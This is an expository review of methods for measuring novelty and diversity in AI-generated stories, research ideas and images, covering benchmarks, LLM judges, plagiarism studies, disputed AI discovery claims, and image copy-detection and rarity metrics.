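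Later papers have mostly used the benchmark to compare methods of increasing diversity. *G2* (2025) reports a better balance of diversity and quality than competing methods for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The method in *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) increased the number of different answers from GPT-4o mini by 28%. If the starting point was the original paper's 2.65 different answers in ten, the increase would raise it to only about 3.4. Chen and colleagues used 100 of the benchmark's prompts but their own scores. They ran an elaborate search for ten system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's request) that make a model behave in different ways. For a small Qwen3 model, these did no better on the benchmark prompts than ten system prompts that a language model wrote without any search, although they did better on three other datasets.

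Other researchers have found that one definition of equivalence doesn't suit every task. Two proofs can reach the same result by different methods, and whether they count as different depends on what the reader wants from them. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) therefore trained a separate classifier for solutions to maths problems. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) gives a language model a different definition for each type of task. However, *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), which measured the diversity of generated scientific hypotheses, found that a language model's judgments of whether two hypotheses were the same varied with the choice of model, the wording of the instructions and the order of the hypotheses. Embeddings have a similar problem, because the number of hypotheses that count as different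 depends on the similarity threshold.

### GENIE: one score per feature

A distance or a class count shows that a story is different, but not how. *GENIE* scores each story separately on several features, in five steps.

1. **Finding the features.** The researchers asked GPT-4.1 ten times to list the main features of creative writing and grouped similar suggestions together. After matching the groups to an existing taxonomy, they used six: agent (the characters), perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere (relationships between characters) and style.
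2. **Writing questions.** For each writing prompt, a smaller model writes questions without seeing the list of features, such as "What is the central conflict involving the alien and the rainforest?" It then discards unsuitable ones, including yes-or-no questions, and assigns each of the rest to one feature. About 17 questions per prompt remain.
3. **Answering them.** Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, answers the questions for each story in as few words as possible and without names. It would write "the baby whale" instead of "Aurora", so renaming a character doesn't make a story look new.
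4. **Comparing the answers.** The same model rates how similar two answers to a question are on a four-point scale. The metric leaves out questions that a story doesn't answer, so that vagueness doesn't earn a high score.
5. **Averaging.** A story's score for a feature is its average dissimilarity over all stories in the reference population and all questions about the feature.

For story $x$, feature $f$, the feature's questions $Q_f$ and population $R$, the score is

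$$G_f(x) = \frac{1}{|Q_f|}\sum_{q \in Q_f} \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \big(1 - \text{sim}(a_q(x), a_q(r))\big)$$

where $a_q(x)$ is the answer to question $q$ for story $x$. The result is a vector of six numbers. One story about an alien in the Amazon scored 0.85 for agent and 0.73 for plot but only 0.34 for setting. The prompt had asked for a rainforest, so the other stories had similar settings.

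A plot score of 0.73 is meaningful only in comparison with plot scores calculated in the same way. When the researchers let the model give longer answers, most scores fell and the ranking of stories changed somewhat (the rank correlation for each feature was between 0.46 and 0.61).

Because the formula averages over the whole population, a copy of an unusual story would keep nearly all of that story's high score. The method could compare each story with only its nearest neighbor instead, but the paper didn't test this.

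### Changing the plot or only the wording

To compare metrics, the researchers had language models rewrite 100 generated stories. For each story and feature, one model proposed three alternatives, such as moving the action from a grocery store to a river barge market, and another edited the story to match while changing as little else as possible. Removing unsuitable results left 1,594 edited stories. The researchers also made three paraphrases of each original. They scored every version with several metrics, using the same population of stories as the reference set each time. The Creativity Index normally looks for matching word sequences on the web, so here it searched these stories instead.

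The table gives effect sizes (Cohen's d) for four of the metrics. For *GENIE*, each row except the last shows the score for the edited feature, and the last row shows the average over all six features.

| Change to the story | GENIE | Cosine distance | NoveltyBench classifier | Creativity Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 1.06 |
| Perspective | 1.01 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 1.17 |
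| Plot | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Setting | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Social atmosphere | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Style | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 1.43 |
| Paraphrase only | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 1.29 |

The Creativity Index responded more to a paraphrase (1.29) than to a new plot (0.93), as expected of a metric based on word sequences. It detected every edit but could not tell new content from new wording. The classifier from *NoveltyBench* responded more to paraphrases than to any edit. *NoveltyBench* trained it on answers to everyday prompts, many of them short, so this is evidence against using it on long stories, not against the benchmark itself. Cosine distance responded well to a new setting but about twice as strongly to a paraphrase as to a new plot. Only *GENIE* responded more to every kind of edit than to paraphrasing.

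Its figure of 0.03 understates the effect of paraphrasing, because positive and negative effects partly cancel out in the average. The effects on individual features ranged from −0.14 (social atmosphere) to 0.12 (plot). Ignoring the signs, the average is about 0.08, still far below the other three metrics.

The researchers also compared the metrics with a reward model trained on readers' preferences. The model gave lower scores to all the rewritten stories, including the paraphrases. Some of the edits were forced (one retold a story in the collective voice of canned goods), so the lower scores probably reflected a loss of quality.

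### Why cosine distance passes one test and seems to fail another

Cosine distance has an effect size of 0.45 for paraphrases, which is usually considered close to medium. Yet the same table marks the distances before and after paraphrasing as statistically equivalent. Both results can be true because they compare the change with different things.

The effect sizes match the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so a tiny change can have a large effect size if it is nearly the same for every story. The equivalence test instead checks whether the average change is smaller than a fifth of the standard deviation of the original scores, and so small compared with the differences between stories.

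Suppose that 300 paraphrases raise a score by 0.0045 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.010. The effect size is 0.45. If the original scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the limit for equivalence is 0.010. The average change is less than half of that, and 300 pairs are enough to estimate it precisely, so the scores pass as equivalent. Compression ratio, a metric based on how well a set of texts compresses with and without the new story, had an even larger effect size for paraphrases, 1.25, and still passed.

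The relevant result depends on how the score will be used. Someone ranking different stories can ignore a change in score that is small compared with the gaps between them. But the same change matters when comparing a generator's average score before and after adjusting its settings, because a small shift in the same direction for every story shows up clearly in the average. If the new settings only made the generator paraphrase its earlier stories, it would seem to have improved.

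Effect sizes also make cosine distance look worse at detecting plot changes than the raw figures do. Calculated from the paper's rounded numbers, the average increase in distance was about 0.011 for a new plot and 0.006 for a paraphrase. The effect size is still smaller for new plots, because some moved a story away from the population and others moved it closer. Even a perfect metric could give such mixed results, since a different plot isn't necessarily a rarer one. By *GENIE*'s own plot score, 23% of the plot edits made a story less novel. So the test favours metrics that move in the same direction for most edits, and a low effect size doesn't always mean that a metric missed the change. However, 0.011 is a very small change compared with the average cosine distance of about 0.34.

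### How far the result can be trusted

The team that designed the winning metric also ran the comparison, and some of the metric's advantage comes from how the test and the metric were designed. The edits follow the same six features that the metric scores, and brief answers without names leave out most of what a paraphrase changes. A different metric might have won a test designed around style, because *GENIE*'s effect was weakest for style.

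Most of the plot edits changed more than the plot. The researchers checked 270 edits and judged that only 22% of the plot edits had left the rest of the story more or less intact, compared with 87% of the setting edits. A new plot also changed the agent score, with an effect size of 0.55. The 0.71 for plot therefore measures the response to the new plot and whatever else changed with it. Cosine distance responded weakly even to this larger change.

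A language model rates how similar two answers are. Its agreement with human annotators (on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.83 for perspective but only 0.55 for plot and 0.53 for social atmosphere. The annotators agreed with each other even less on plot (0.44) and social atmosphere (0.43), so people don't judge these features consistently either.

People checked parts of the method, such as the questions and the similarity ratings, but nobody asked readers whether stories with higher scores seemed more original. The test shows that the metric responds to changes in content and not to paraphrasing, but it doesn't show that the ranking matches readers' judgments of novelty. The metric has been tried only on stories, and the researchers make no claim about scientific writing, code or essays.

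The reference population must also resemble the outputs in length and kind. The researchers tried a method called verbalized sampling, in which a model writes several responses along with their probabilities. Scores rose significantly for five of the six features, more than with any other method. But the responses averaged 98 words, while the stories in the population averaged 488, so the researchers concluded that the comparison was not representative. Questions about turning points and pacing have different answers for very short stories, whether or not their ideas are new. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* controls for length by scoring passages of 50, 100 and so on up to 500 tokens separately and comparing models with people only at the same length.

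Because the questions are specific to a prompt, the method also needs a set of stories written for that prompt. This study had about 70 stories per prompt on average. Scoring one story against 50 others takes about a minute on two data-centre graphics processors. The method is practical for a benchmark with fixed prompts, but it can't score the novelty of a single story written without a prompt.

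Asking a model for a different answer each time can seem much more effective by one of these metrics than by another. In *NoveltyBench*, it brought three models up to the level of a group of people, as measured by the number of different answers. In the tests of *GENIE*, which used other models and long stories, a similar instruction raised no feature's score by more than 0.03, while editing a story's perspective raised its perspective score by 0.35. Besides using different models and tasks, the two papers measure different things, since a model can avoid repeating itself and still write what other models have already written.

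## Judging novelty by people, language models and searches of earlier work

Word-sequence counts and embedding distances compare an output with a fixed collection of texts. People judging novelty compare it with whatever they remember or can look up. A language model used as a judge (an LLM judge) relies on what it retained from training and on any documents that a search returns. Nobody can list everything that people or LLM judges draw on, and copied work looks new to any judge who hasn't come across the original.

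Suppose a magazine receives the lighthouse story, and an obscure story from 1970 has the same plot. Three editors rate the submission's novelty from 1 to 10. The only editor who has read the older story gives it a 1, and the other two give it a 7, so the average is 5. The first editor can name the older story, which settles whether the plot is new, while the other two ratings show only that those editors don't know it. Averaging the ratings obscures this match, just as averaging distances over a whole reference set obscures a single close match.

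A judge can prove that something is not new by producing the earlier work. A verdict that it is new means only that the judge recalled or found no earlier work, so its reliability depends on how thorough the search was.

### Ratings, comparisons and searches

Judges commonly rate novelty on a scale. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked experts to rate research ideas from 1 to 10, defined what the scores meant and required written reasons. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the experts linked to existing papers as evidence that an idea wasn't novel. Ratings are easy to average, but a judge can give nearly everything the same rating. In tests reported in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, language models that scored novelty directly rarely used the bottom of the scale, and some gave almost identical scores to every text.

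In a paired comparison, the judge chooses between two outputs instead of scoring each one. Si and colleagues found that language models were poor at predicting a conference paper's review scores, but when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given one accepted and one rejected paper, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. They therefore ranked generated ideas in a five-round tournament, which paired ideas with similar records and gave a point for each win. A tournament only ranks ideas against each other, so an idea copied from an existing paper can still win.

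Panels of experts have a larger reference set within their field, but they are expensive to recruit. A cheaper option is an LLM judge with access to a literature search. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, describe how Si and colleagues' system checks its own proposals:

1. A language model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and uses the results to write better ones. It stops after ten rounds or 100 papers.
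2. The model scores the papers for relevance and keeps the ten most similar to the proposal.
3. It compares the proposal with each of the ten and discards the proposal if any of them is substantially the same.

The check can fail at each step. The queries may miss the source, the relevance scores may push it out of the top ten, or the model may not recognise the same method described in different words. If each step worked 80% of the time, the check would catch about half of the copies. In practice, it removed about 1% of the proposals.

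Language models may also neglect novelty unless asked about it. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a study by Shin and colleagues in which generated reviews of papers focused on technical validity and covered novelty less than expert reviews did.

### Four metrics on the same texts

The choice of judge can change the conclusion. Wang and colleagues noted in their review that language models show strong creative performance in studies using semantic metrics but substantial limitations in studies using expert rubrics. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* compared four kinds of metric on texts that people had already sorted into more and less creative groups.

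The test covered three kinds of text. For creative writing, it compared 150 film plots by people with 150 by language models. For problem-solving, it compared unconventional uses of everyday objects with conventional solutions. For research ideas, it used the introductions of 513 accepted and 513 rejected papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference, matched on reviewers' scores for soundness and presentation.

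Perplexity here is based on a language model's predictions instead of counts from a corpus. Syntactic templates are common sequences of parts of speech, such as "determiner, noun, verb", and a more original text should contain fewer of them. In the table, the group that people considered more creative comes first in each pair.

| Texts compared | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Texts containing a common template | LLM judge |
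|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film plots: human / generated | 0.72 / 0.53 | 7.03 / 7.36 | 77% / 97% | 2.69 / 2.02 |
| Solutions: unconventional / conventional | 0.76 / 0.75 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 39% / 32% | 3.02 / 2.60 |
| Introductions: accepted / rejected | 0.71 / 0.71 | 8.62 / 8.50 | 55% / 63% | 2.84 / 2.85 |

No metric clearly favoured the more creative group in all three domains. The Creativity Index separated the more creative film plots from the less creative ones, but it did not separate the groups in the other two domains. Perplexity was slightly higher for the less creative group in two domains, and the differences between groups were all small compared with the variation within each group. Unconventional solutions contained common templates more often than conventional ones.

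The metrics' scores also differed when the same plot was told in different words. The researchers collected three summaries of each film in a set, one from Wikipedia and one from each of two spoiler websites. The share of summaries with a common template was 70% for Wikipedia, 85% for one spoiler site and 5% for the other. The average Creativity Index ranged from 0.65 to 0.72. The LLM judge's scores were steadier, averaging 2.85, 2.85 and 2.65.

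The judge did badly in a further test, which counted a plot as creative only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. It classified 51% of the plots correctly, which the paper describes as close to random guessing. But it accepted only three plots, all by people, and rejected the other 297, including 98% of the human plots, which suggests that the threshold was far too strict. The average scores in the table differ by about one standard deviation. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the averages would classify about 69% of the plots correctly.

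A lower threshold wouldn't help with the paper introductions, because the two groups had almost the same average. The judge's scores for a paper's contribution correlated at only 0.159 with the human reviewers' scores. The test itself may be part of the problem, since reviewers read whole papers and the judge received only the introductions.

The judge's verdicts were also unstable. When the question was changed from whether a solution was "conventional" to whether it was "unconventional", its answers conflicted in about 20% of cases. The researchers also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 20 problem-solving cases three times each. It reached the same verdict all three times in only 40% of the cases, and more than half of those verdicts were wrong, so it was both consistent and right in about three cases out of 20. Twenty cases are too few for a precise error rate, and newer models may do better. Anyone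 using an LLM judge can easily repeat this check before relying on a single verdict.

### A judge whose ratings conflict with its own perplexity

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, compared 100 stories posted on Reddit with 100 written by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5 for novelty, originality, surprise and eight other qualities, without knowing who or what had written them. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, rated the same qualities.

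The researchers first had the model rate all eleven qualities at once, but the ratings were too strongly correlated. For example, a polished story with a stale idea got high marks for both fluency and originality. They therefore had the model rate each quality separately, with no record of its other ratings.

The volunteers rated the two groups of stories about equally novel, averaging 3.03 for the human stories and 3.18 for the generated ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The model's averages were 4.20 and 4.90, and it gave every generated story the maximum for originality. The paper calls this self-preference, but none of the stories came from a Llama model, so the judge seems to rate machine-written prose higher in general. Scores from a judge that gives every generated story full marks can't show which of a generator's outputs are original.

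For the human stories, the judge's novelty ratings had no statistically significant correlation with the volunteers'. The correlation was 0.01 for surprise and highest, at 0.31, for how detailed a story was. The volunteers' averages are noisy because each story had only about 2.2 ratings. If two volunteers' ratings typically correlated at 0.3, even a perfect predictor of average opinion would correlate with these averages at only about 0.70, but that much noise can't explain a correlation of 0.01.

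The researchers also computed each story's perplexity with the same model that rated the stories. If the ratings reflected how improbable the text was under the model, stories with higher perplexity should have received higher novelty ratings. Instead, perplexity correlated negatively with the ratings, moderately for novelty and originality and weakly for surprise.

Combining the two groups of stories probably exaggerates the negative correlation. Among the generated stories alone, perplexity had a very weak positive correlation with the judge's ratings, so the negative correlation must come from the human stories or from differences between the two groups. Spelling mistakes and awkward sentences are a plausible cause, since they raise perplexity and may also lower the judge's ratings. Perplexity and a model's stated rating aren't interchangeable measures of novelty. Neither is a good substitute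 for readers, as the volunteers also gave slightly lower ratings to stories with higher perplexity.

### Research ideas from people and from a language model

Research ideas are a useful test for human judges because earlier work is on record and experts know much of it. Si and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of human and generated ideas. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each, on one of seven topics such as bias or factual accuracy. For every human idea, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced one on the same topic. The system generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates, and used a tournament to rank the 200 or so that were left. A third group contained the generated ideas that a member of Si's team chose by hand as the best.

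All the ideas followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in a uniform style. In a small test, experts could then identify the generated ideas no better than chance. The 79 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, spent about half an hour on each review.

The average novelty score was 4.84 for the human ideas, 5.64 for the generated ones and 5.81 for those chosen by hand. The gap between the first two groups was moderate, and it was statistically significant whether the researchers analysed the data by review, by idea or by reviewer. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a random review of a generated idea gives a higher score than a random review of a human idea about 62% of the time.

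The human ideas may not have been the writers' best work. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared typical ideas from experts with generated ideas that had been selected as the best of a large pool.

Reviewers also disagreed a lot. The researchers split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked whether both halves placed it among the best or the worst ideas. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 66% and 71.9% in two sets of conference reviews. The average over a hundred reviews can still be reliable, but a single idea's score from two to four reviewers is weak evidence about that idea.

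The best LLM judge agreed with the experts 53.3% of the time, and the worst, from a system called *The AI Scientist*, agreed 43.3% of the time. The percentages for all five judges are consistent with a test set of 60 ideas. If the set was that size, the best judge fell short of the experts' agreement with each other by fewer than two ideas. There is stronger evidence that neither the models nor the experts did much better than chance.

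### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to researchers who hadn't written them. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea, running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

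| Source of idea | Novelty score before | Novelty score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (19 ideas) | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Language model (24 ideas) | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |

The difference between the two changes was statistically significant (p = 0.025), and the generated ideas lost their lead. The human ideas were then slightly ahead, but with only 43 projects this gap could be due to chance.

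Running an experiment doesn't change what earlier researchers have published, and the researchers who carried out the ideas altered only experimental details such as datasets, making about three changes per idea in both groups. The drop must therefore come mainly from what the reviewers saw and how they judged it. The finished papers may have described the methods in enough detail for experts to recognise them, or weak results may have made reviewers less generous about everything. The generated ideas lost even more on effectiveness (1.88 points), and the overall score correlated strongly with all the other scores, which fits the second explanation. The published ratings don't show which explanation is right, but under either one, a score for a written proposal poorly predicts the novelty score of the finished work.

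### Experts search for the originals

Gupta and Pruthi instead told 13 expert researchers to assume that a set of machine-written documents contained plagiarism and to look for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals made with Si and colleagues' system, four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten example papers by *The AI Scientist*. The experts rated each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (its method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted both 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the source papers' authors to check the claims.

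In the final count, 18 documents (36%) had a 4 or 5. Source authors had confirmed 12 of these (24% of all documents), and the other six were unverified because Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the source authors. Gupta and Pruthi asked only about documents that initially scored 4 or 5, and six of those dropped to a 2 or 3 after verification. Source authors therefore upheld the charge in 12 of the 18 cases they judged. At the same rate, four of the six unverified cases would hold up, making the total 32%.

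The confirmed cases included 5 of the 14 showcased documents (two of Si and colleagues' four examples and three of the ten papers by *The AI Scientist*) and 7 of the 36 new proposals. The numbers are small, but there is no sign that picking the most impressive outputs had filtered out copies. All the documents that scored 5 had passed an automated literature check. Gupta and Pruthi then asked GPT-4o to disguise the content of known papers as new proposals, and found that automated detectors were inadequate even for detecting these deliberate copies.

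These results don't contradict the higher novelty ratings in the first study. A reviewer who doesn't know the source will rate a well-disguised copy as novel, and half an hour leaves little time to search. Reviewers who expect plagiarism search harder, but they may also mistake ordinary borrowing for plagiarism, which could make the plagiarism rate too high. The experts' limited time could also make it too low.

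Gupta and Pruthi's study had no human-written proposals for comparison. Researchers also reinvent or borrow methods, so the 24% doesn't show that the system copies more than people do. A fairer test would mix human and generated proposals, hide their origin and ask experts to search equally hard for the sources of both.

### Disputed discoveries

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, replied that the model had found existing papers that solved them. His site lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, so Weil's claim that the problems were unsolved relied on one mathematician's knowledge of the literature. Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had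 also publicised the results, said he had meant only that the model found solutions in the literature, which he considered useful because such searches are hard.

The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system is harder to settle because the earlier work was unpublished. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unknown system, called ART, in viruses that infect bacteria. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and picked out 20 promising enzymes. An agent noticed that the gene for one of them was next to a series of short DNA repeats and a gene for an unidentified protein. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Nobody yet knows what ART does.

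Anthropic claimed only part of this as new. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, the company acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme and said its own contribution was recognising the pattern of repeats beside it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the system for four years. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". His group hadn't published its work, but he had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. He told the New York Times he was concerned that Anthropic had used this material to train later models,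 according to the Irish Times version of the article, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It also said that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. NDTV reported no established evidence that the company had used Mestre's work.

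Both sides could be right about novelty because they use different reference sets. Anthropic compared its finding with published research, and none of the reports names an earlier paper that describes the repeats. Mestre compared it with his own manuscripts. If his account is accurate, the finding was new to the literature but not to science, and no literature search could have revealed the earlier work.

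Whether Claude reached the result independently is a separate question. Mestre says his group found the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago by analysing data from a 2022 experiment. According to The Insider's Russian-language report, *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, these are the same data that Anthropic says its AI located by itself. Two groups analysing the same data can reach the same result without any contact, so the match alone doesn't show that Claude drew on Mestre's drafts. The Irish Times noted that a mathematician had raised a similar concern about a problem OpenAI claimed to have solved, because he had been using the company's AI to work on it. Dated drafts could establish who found something first, but establishing independence would require checking what went into the model's training, which outsiders can't currently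 do.

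## Images: near-copies, feature distances and rarity

The representation mostly determines what an image novelty score can detect, as it does for text. Comparing pixels is the loosest option, because almost any edit makes an image count as new. Copy detectors are stricter because they ignore common edits. Distances between embeddings from a network such as CLIP can be stricter still, because they may also ignore a change of style.

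### Pixels and copy detectors

Suppose an image generator outputs a photograph from its training set with the edges cropped and the colours slightly warmer. Almost every pixel has changed, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison counts the copy as new. Even a one-pixel shift can change every pixel. If an image consists of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel swaps the two colours everywhere, but a viewer sees the same pattern.

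Pixel distances agree poorly with human measures of similarity. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) compared several representations with human measures of how similar pairs of image categories are. The rank correlations for pixels were 0.15 and 0.20 on two datasets and 0.29 on a third, which had too few pairs for a clear result. For trained networks, they ranged from 0.23 to 0.91.

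A copy detector searches a database for edited copies of an image. Pizzi, Roy and colleagues introduced a widely used one, SSCD, in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). Its training pulls the embeddings of edited versions of one image together and pushes those of different images apart. An extra loss term spreads the embeddings out evenly, which widens the gap between each image and its closest neighbours (*Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection*, 2024). Two images count as copies if their similarity exceeds a threshold. On a 2021 benchmark, SSCD beat SimCLR, a general-purpose image network, by 48 percentage points.

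*MONET* (2026) presents an open dataset for training text-to-image models and removes near-copies from it in two passes. The first uses perceptual hashing, which reduces an image to a short code for its coarse pattern of light and dark. Hashing misses copies that have been flipped horizontally, heavily cropped, shifted in colour, watermarked or given a new background. The second pass, using SSCD, found another 5.22 million images to remove.

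Ignoring a replaced background is useful for removing duplicates but risky for measuring novelty. If the generator kept the lighthouse and put it on the moon, SSCD might still match it to the original photograph. *MONET* also reports wrong matches, with similarities above 0.9, among images that share a template. Two concert posters with the same layout but different bands could be matched, for example. A copy detector's false positive becomes a false negative for novelty, because the new image is counted as a copy.

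Copy detection matters because image generators can reproduce their training images, as *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) found Stable Diffusion did with some of its own. The paper also warned that such models might assemble a collage from several training images. A search for the closest whole image can miss a collage, because the collage need not be very similar to any single training image.

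### What CLIP and DINO treat as similar

CLIP, which researchers also apply to simulations, learns from images paired with captions, while the DINO networks learn from images alone. Either can supply the embeddings for a nearest-neighbour score, but the resulting scores measure different kinds of similarity.

*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compared two networks, CLIP and DINO, by searching a large image collection for pairs that one network gave a similarity above 0.8 and the other a similarity below 0.5. CLIP grouped images that showed the same type of object or contained the same text, even if their styles differed. DINO responded more to colour schemes and less to changes in orientation. Because the researchers picked extreme pairs, the examples show how the networks can disagree but not how often they do.

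A watercolour of a lighthouse would probably be close to a photograph of the same lighthouse in CLIP's embedding space, so a generator that invented a new style of painting would get a low novelty score. DINO is more likely to separate the two images if their colours differ. But it may also separate the photograph from a copy with a colour filter, which is a trivial variation.

Networks also differ in how much they respond to composition. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) mapped which parts of an image influenced a metric when it used different networks. With CLIP, these were usually a few main objects, such as a bed or a person's lips, while with DINOv2 they covered more of the image's overall structure. A metric using DINOv2 would therefore be more likely to register the change if a generated picture moved a lighthouse into a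 corner and filled the rest with sea.

New combinations of familiar objects are harder for both. A lighthouse growing out of a teacup is a new idea, unlike a lighthouse standing behind one, but an embedding that mostly records objects may place the two pictures close together because they contain the same objects.

*VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) offers a partial solution for prompts such as "a new type of pet". It compares the image with words instead of other images:

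$$T(x) = \cos(z, t_c) - \max_j \cos(z, t_j)$$

Here $z$ is the image's CLIP embedding, $t_c$ is the embedding of the broad category ("pet") and each $t_j$ is the embedding of a known type ("cat", "dog"). An image with a similarity of 0.27 to "pet", 0.22 to "cat" and 0.20 to "dog" scores 0.05. A positive score means the image fits the category better than it fits any listed type. The list is the reference set, so an ordinary iguana could score well if iguanas weren't on it. The paper also counts how often GPT-4o can't name the specific type of object. Since GPT-4o couldn't name the type of an unrecognisable blob either, the paper separately checks whether the image shows a pet at all.

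A distance can also be trained on human judgments. DreamSim combines CLIP, OpenCLIP (another version of CLIP) and DINO. Its developers fine-tuned it on about 20,000 image triplets in which people had chosen which of two images was more like a third, according to *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024). This makes DreamSim a better model of visual similarity, but people can find two pictures similar and still consider one of them original.

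### Scores for a single image

As with text, the simplest score for one image is its distance to the nearest training image. *Toward A Neuro-inspired Creative Decoder* (2019) uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image, measured both in the original data and in the model's internal representation. With $k$ above 1, an exact copy of a single training image can go unnoticed, as it can when distances are averaged.

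Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Rarity Score*, instead measured how sparse the training data is around the image. They draw a sphere around each training image $r$ that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour. If $\rho_k(r)$ is the sphere's radius, the rarity of a generated image $x$ is the radius of the smallest sphere that contains it:

$$\text{Rarity}(x) = \min_{r:\; d(x,r) \le \rho_k(r)} \rho_k(r)$$

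Common images have close neighbours and small spheres, while rare images have large ones. An image outside every sphere gets no score, because it may be an artefact.

Authenticity, introduced in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021), is meant to detect copying. It gives each generated image a verdict, and the average verdict is the score for the whole set. *TVineSynth* (2025) describes the verdict as the result of a likelihood-ratio test. In practice, the test compares two distances. If $r^*$ is the training image nearest to $x$, then $x$ is authentic if it is further from $r^*$ than the nearest other training image is:

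$$d(x, r^*) > \rho_1(r^*)$$

The three scores can disagree completely. Suppose a single number describes each image, and the training images lie at 0, 1, 2, 10 and 14. With $k = 1$, the first three have spheres of radius 1 and the last two have radius 4.

| Generated image | Position | Distance to nearest training image | Rarity | Authentic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant of common images | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
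| Exact copy of a rare image | 10 | 0 | 4 | No |
| Halfway between two rare images | 12 | 2 | 4 | No |
| Unlike any training image | 5 | 3 | None | Yes |

An exact copy of a rare training image can get the same rarity score as an image halfway between two rare ones, because the score depends on the neighbourhood and not on the distance to the nearest image. A high score is therefore not evidence against copying. The image furthest from the training data gets no score. Han and colleagues set $k$ to 3 partly because this kept the share of unscored images below 30%. That still leaves out many images, probably including any radically new ones.

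Within these limits, the rarity score identifies images that look unusual. Among generated faces, plain, formal portraits scored lowest, and faces with colourful make-up or elaborate hats scored highest. Among wild animals, typical tigers scored low and pale-furred lionesses scored high. Pale lionesses are rare in that dataset, but few people would call a picture of one original.

A different weakness of authenticity is that a badly distorted image could pass because it is far from everything, as the image at 5 does in the example. Stein and colleagues found signs of this problem in real generators. They calculated the authentic share for models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, then recalculated it using test images that the models had never seen. The results barely changed, although they should have if the score measured memorisation. The researchers suggest that the score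 mainly reflects image quality.

Authenticity can also conflict with coverage of the training data. *Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Score-based Diffusion in Latent Space* (2023) found that when more of the real data had a synthetic example nearby, authenticity usually fell, and the sum of the two scores stayed nearly constant. The study used tabular data instead of images, but the authenticity test is the same.

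Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copies directly with a calibrated pixel distance, even though it takes manual tuning. With 100,000 images from each of 41 generators, they found exact copies from most models trained on CIFAR-10 but no conclusive evidence of any from those trained on the three larger datasets. Pixel distance is a poor measure of novelty but works well for finding exact copies. It misses looser copies, such as the same scene with different pixels. For one large ImageNet model, they estimated that these looser copies made up less than 0.5% of its images.

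### Scores for a set of images

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, estimates how many different images a set effectively contains. For $n$ images, let $K$ be the matrix of similarities between every pair, with 1 for identical images and 0 for completely different ones. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is the exponential of their entropy:

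$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

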